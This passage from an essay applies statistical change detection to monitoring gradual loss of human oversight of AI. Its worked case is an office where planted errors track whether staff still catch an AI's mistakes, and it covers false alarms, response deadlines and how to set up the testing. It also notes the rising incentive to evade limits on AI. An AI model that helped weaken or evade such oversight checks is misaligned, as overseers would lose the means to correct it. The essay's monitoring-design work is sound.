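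Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring several indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. They also want early warnings of feedback between these areas, such as AI systems taking part in lobbying.

Twenty independent charts, each with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 1,000, produce a false alarm about every 50 periods, or every four years for monthly data. Bzik (2024), a statistician writing for the standards organisation ASTM, describes a factory that charts 40 measurements on each of nine batches a day. With three-sigma limits, it averages nearly one false alarm a day and has three or more on about 7.5% of days. Bzik recommends widening the limits until staff can handle the number of alarms, while keeping the limits away from the level at which the process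 fails.

Wider limits add little delay in detecting a slow trend. Each chart needs an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 20,000 to bring the rate across twenty charts back to one false alarm per 1,000 months. By the corrected cube-root formula, this delays detection of the office's falling catch rate by about four months, from 20 to 24.

A long average wait for a false alarm (ARL<sub>0</sub>) doesn't make an alarm credible. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no procedure with a finite ARL<sub>0</sub> can keep the share of reported changes that are false below 100% in every situation. For example, if no indicator ever changes and the agency publishes a report at its first alarm, every change in that report is false, even if the alarm took a thousand years to come.

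They instead propose capping the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. An agency that expects to monitor for 240 months and accepts that on average 10% of the indicators it reports may be false would set the cap at 0.1/240, or 1/2,400 per month. This cap also guarantees an ARL<sub>0</sub> of at least 2,400 months.

Their procedure gives each indicator a score similar to the Shiryaev–Roberts sum and lowers the threshold when several scores are high together. With twenty indicators and this cap, a single changed indicator must score 48,000, but if ten have changed, each needs only 4,800. For linear trends, the simple cube-root formula implies that this tenfold lower threshold shortens the delay by only about 8%. The procedure allows the indicators to depend on one another, as long as each score remains valid even if the agency uses all the data to decide when to stop.

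Pooling the data can save more time. If eight offices have the same falling catch rate and independent noise, averaging them halves the delay from 20 months to 10. But offices may share some of their noise, for instance when all of them install a software update that makes errors harder to see. With a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two of them, the variance of an average of m offices is

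$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}\,\sigma^2.$$

For eight offices and ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.39σ² instead of 0.125σ², and the delay is about 15 months. Adding more offices can't reduce the delay below about 13.5 months, because the shared noise doesn't average out.

Pooling also assumes that all the offices are declining. If only one of the eight is, and the noise is independent, the delay doubles to about 40 months. Bzik recommends also keeping charts of the individual measurements, with wider limits than usual. The pooled chart is then meant to detect a general decline, and the separate charts a severe decline in one office.

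### How much time is left to respond?

An alarm helps only if people can still do something about the decline. Suppose the office considers a catch rate below 80% unacceptable and would need three years to hire and train enough people to restore proper checks. The rate would fall another 6 points in that time, so the alarm has to come before the rate drops below 86%, which happens two years after the decline begins.

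Even when the average delay is 20 months, some alarms come after this deadline. The table gives the approximate chance that an alarm comes within 24 months.

| Planted errors | One false alarm in 144 years | One false alarm in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a month | 80% | 96% |
| 100 a year | 16% | 65% |

Noise alone would set off either chart within 24 months almost one time in five, so some of the alarms in the last column would be due to noise rather than the trend.

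In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) fix a minimum ARL<sub>0</sub> and maximise the probability that the alarm comes within a set number of observations after the change. Later alarms count as misses, and all alarms within the window count equally. If the window is a single observation, the best rule is a Shewhart chart. For longer windows, their rule adds up the likelihood ratios only for changes that could have begun recently enough for an alarm now to meet the deadline.

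The theory covers steps of a known size, not trends. It also treats every late alarm as worthless, which makes sense only if nobody can recover after the deadline. For the office, an alarm after 25 months is nearly as useful as one after 24, so a chart should not discard older evidence of a decline.

Faster declines are easier to detect but leave less time to raise an alarm. If L is the tolerable loss, b is the yearly decline and R is the response time in years, an alarm has to come within L/b − R years. The table applies this limit to the monthly test with one false alarm in 144 years.

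| Yearly decline | Time available, 3-year response | Time available, 1-year response | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 84 months | 108 months | 32 months |
| 2 points | 24 months | 48 months | 20 months |
| 2.5 points | 12 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| 4 points | none | 18 months | 14 months |

If human influence falls by 4 points a year and a response takes three years, even an alarm on the first day would come too late. Cutting the response time to one year helps far more than any change to the chart could.

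Ecologists take a similar view of regime shifts, in which an ecosystem abruptly changes state. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) explains that by the time society notices such a shift, reversing it is often impossible or too expensive. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, suggest defining critical levels of an indicator instead of only looking for change in it, and call for policymaking that can respond faster.

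Nobody knows the critical levels for human influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list them among the open research questions. They also warn that a loss of influence may weaken the usual means of correcting course. If so, the response time R grows as the decline continues instead of staying at three years, and the real deadline is earlier than the one the formula gives. An institution can still choose a tolerable loss, but it should leave a generous margin.

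### Are more false alarms worth it?

Accepting a false alarm every 10 years instead of every 144 raises the monthly test's chance of meeting the deadline from 80% to 96%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a decline is and how much harm a false alarm or a missed deadline would do.

Suppose there is a 10% chance in any decade that a decline begins. The looser limit prevents a missed deadline in 1.6% of decades and adds 0.93 false alarms per decade. It is worth using if a missed deadline is at least 58 times as bad as a needless investigation. The figure is 19 for the yearly test, which gains more from the looser limit. Someone who thinks a decline is ten times less likely would have to consider a missed deadline ten times as bad to choose the looser limit. People who disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is will therefore also disagree about where to set the limits,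 even if they accept the same statistics.

The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who receive them. Intensive care units are the standard cautionary example. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* reports that fewer than 23% of their alarms require any action. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored.

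One false alarm a decade won't wear out an office's staff like that, but most of the office's alarms could still be false. If the chance of a real decline is 10% per decade, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. With one false alarm every 144 years, about four in ten would be false. Tornado warnings are a closer comparison, since any one place receives few of them and about 75% of US warnings are false alarms.

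Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people less careful. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The effect was about as large as that of longer warning times, so the paper concludes that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for better detection.

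Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* found that the actual share did predict behaviour, but not what people believed the share to be.

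The casualty study is the best evidence on harm because it is based on deaths rather than on what people say they would do, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis did not account for. None of these studies covers an alarm that sounds once a decade and that officials have months to investigate, but they do give a reason not to assume that false alarms are harmless.

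False alarms also do harm if the response is drastic. An office that switched off its AI at every alarm would delay people's benefits, usually for no reason. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that it is sometimes enough to watch the process more closely after a signal, without a full investigation.

When the chart tracks a catch rate, a second test can screen out most false alarms. By the time the looser monthly chart signals, the true rate has typically fallen from 90% to 87.3%. The testers could then plant 1,000 new errors and confirm the alarm only if the staff catch fewer than 88.65% of them, the midpoint between those two rates. This would dismiss about 92% of false alarms and confirm about 90% of true ones. Confirmed false alarms would occur about once in 130 years, nearly as rarely as with the strict limit. The detection delay would grow only by the time the second test takes.

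An economist can't check an alarm about the labour share by quickly measuring it again, because next year's figure won't arrive any sooner. The case for accepting more false alarms is therefore strongest for indicators that people can quickly remeasure.

### What the monitoring would need

The office has to collect baseline readings before the decline begins, because it can't test last year's staff afterward. With only 12 months of baseline readings, the 20-month detection delay grows to about 26 months, and with 36 months of readings it is about 23. Some other indicators can be measured later. Old laws are still on file, so an analyst could measure the complexity of legislation for every year of the past century with the same method.

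In most offices, the easiest improvement is to plant more errors. Doubling them to 200 a month cuts the detection delay from 20 months to 16. The errors must also stay equally difficult to catch over time. In the *EduPanel* study, experts caught 55% of errors of four points on the rating scale but only 29% of two-point errors. If the testers replaced a tenth of the larger errors with smaller ones, the catch rate would fall by 2.6 percentage points, more than a year's worth of the decline they are trying to detect.

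The catch rate also depends on how often staff encounter errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, so its overseers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports insert their fake weapon images partly to counter this effect and partly to give screeners feedback. The test therefore also trains staff, and planting fewer errors could by itself lower the catch rate. The second test after an alarm should spread its 1,000 errors over proportionally more cases, so that planted errors remain equally frequent.

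Zwetsloot and colleagues quote Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart, who called statistical quality control "90% engineering and 10% statistics". They recommend involving managers and the people who run the process from the start, when choosing what to measure. For the office, this group would also have to write down the lowest tolerable catch rate before any results come in. Otherwise, people could argue after each small fall that the new rate is acceptable.

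The testers should not report to the managers whose department they test, and they need a way to grade the results without using the AI that the staff oversee. Those managers also shouldn't be able to cut the testing budget after a bad year, because that would leave a gap in the record when the readings matter most.

Finally, someone must be obliged to act on a signal, and Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a written plan that specifies what to do after one. The office's plan could require the second test within a month, name the official who receives the result, and reserve money for hiring people to check the AI's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that limits on AI will often mean giving up something valuable, and that the incentive to evade them will grow with that sacrifice. The office is more likely to accept the sacrifice before it depends on the AI than after several years of savings.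 Each year, staff could also rehearse the response by handling a week's claims without the AI, which would show whether three years is still a realistic estimate of the time the office needs.
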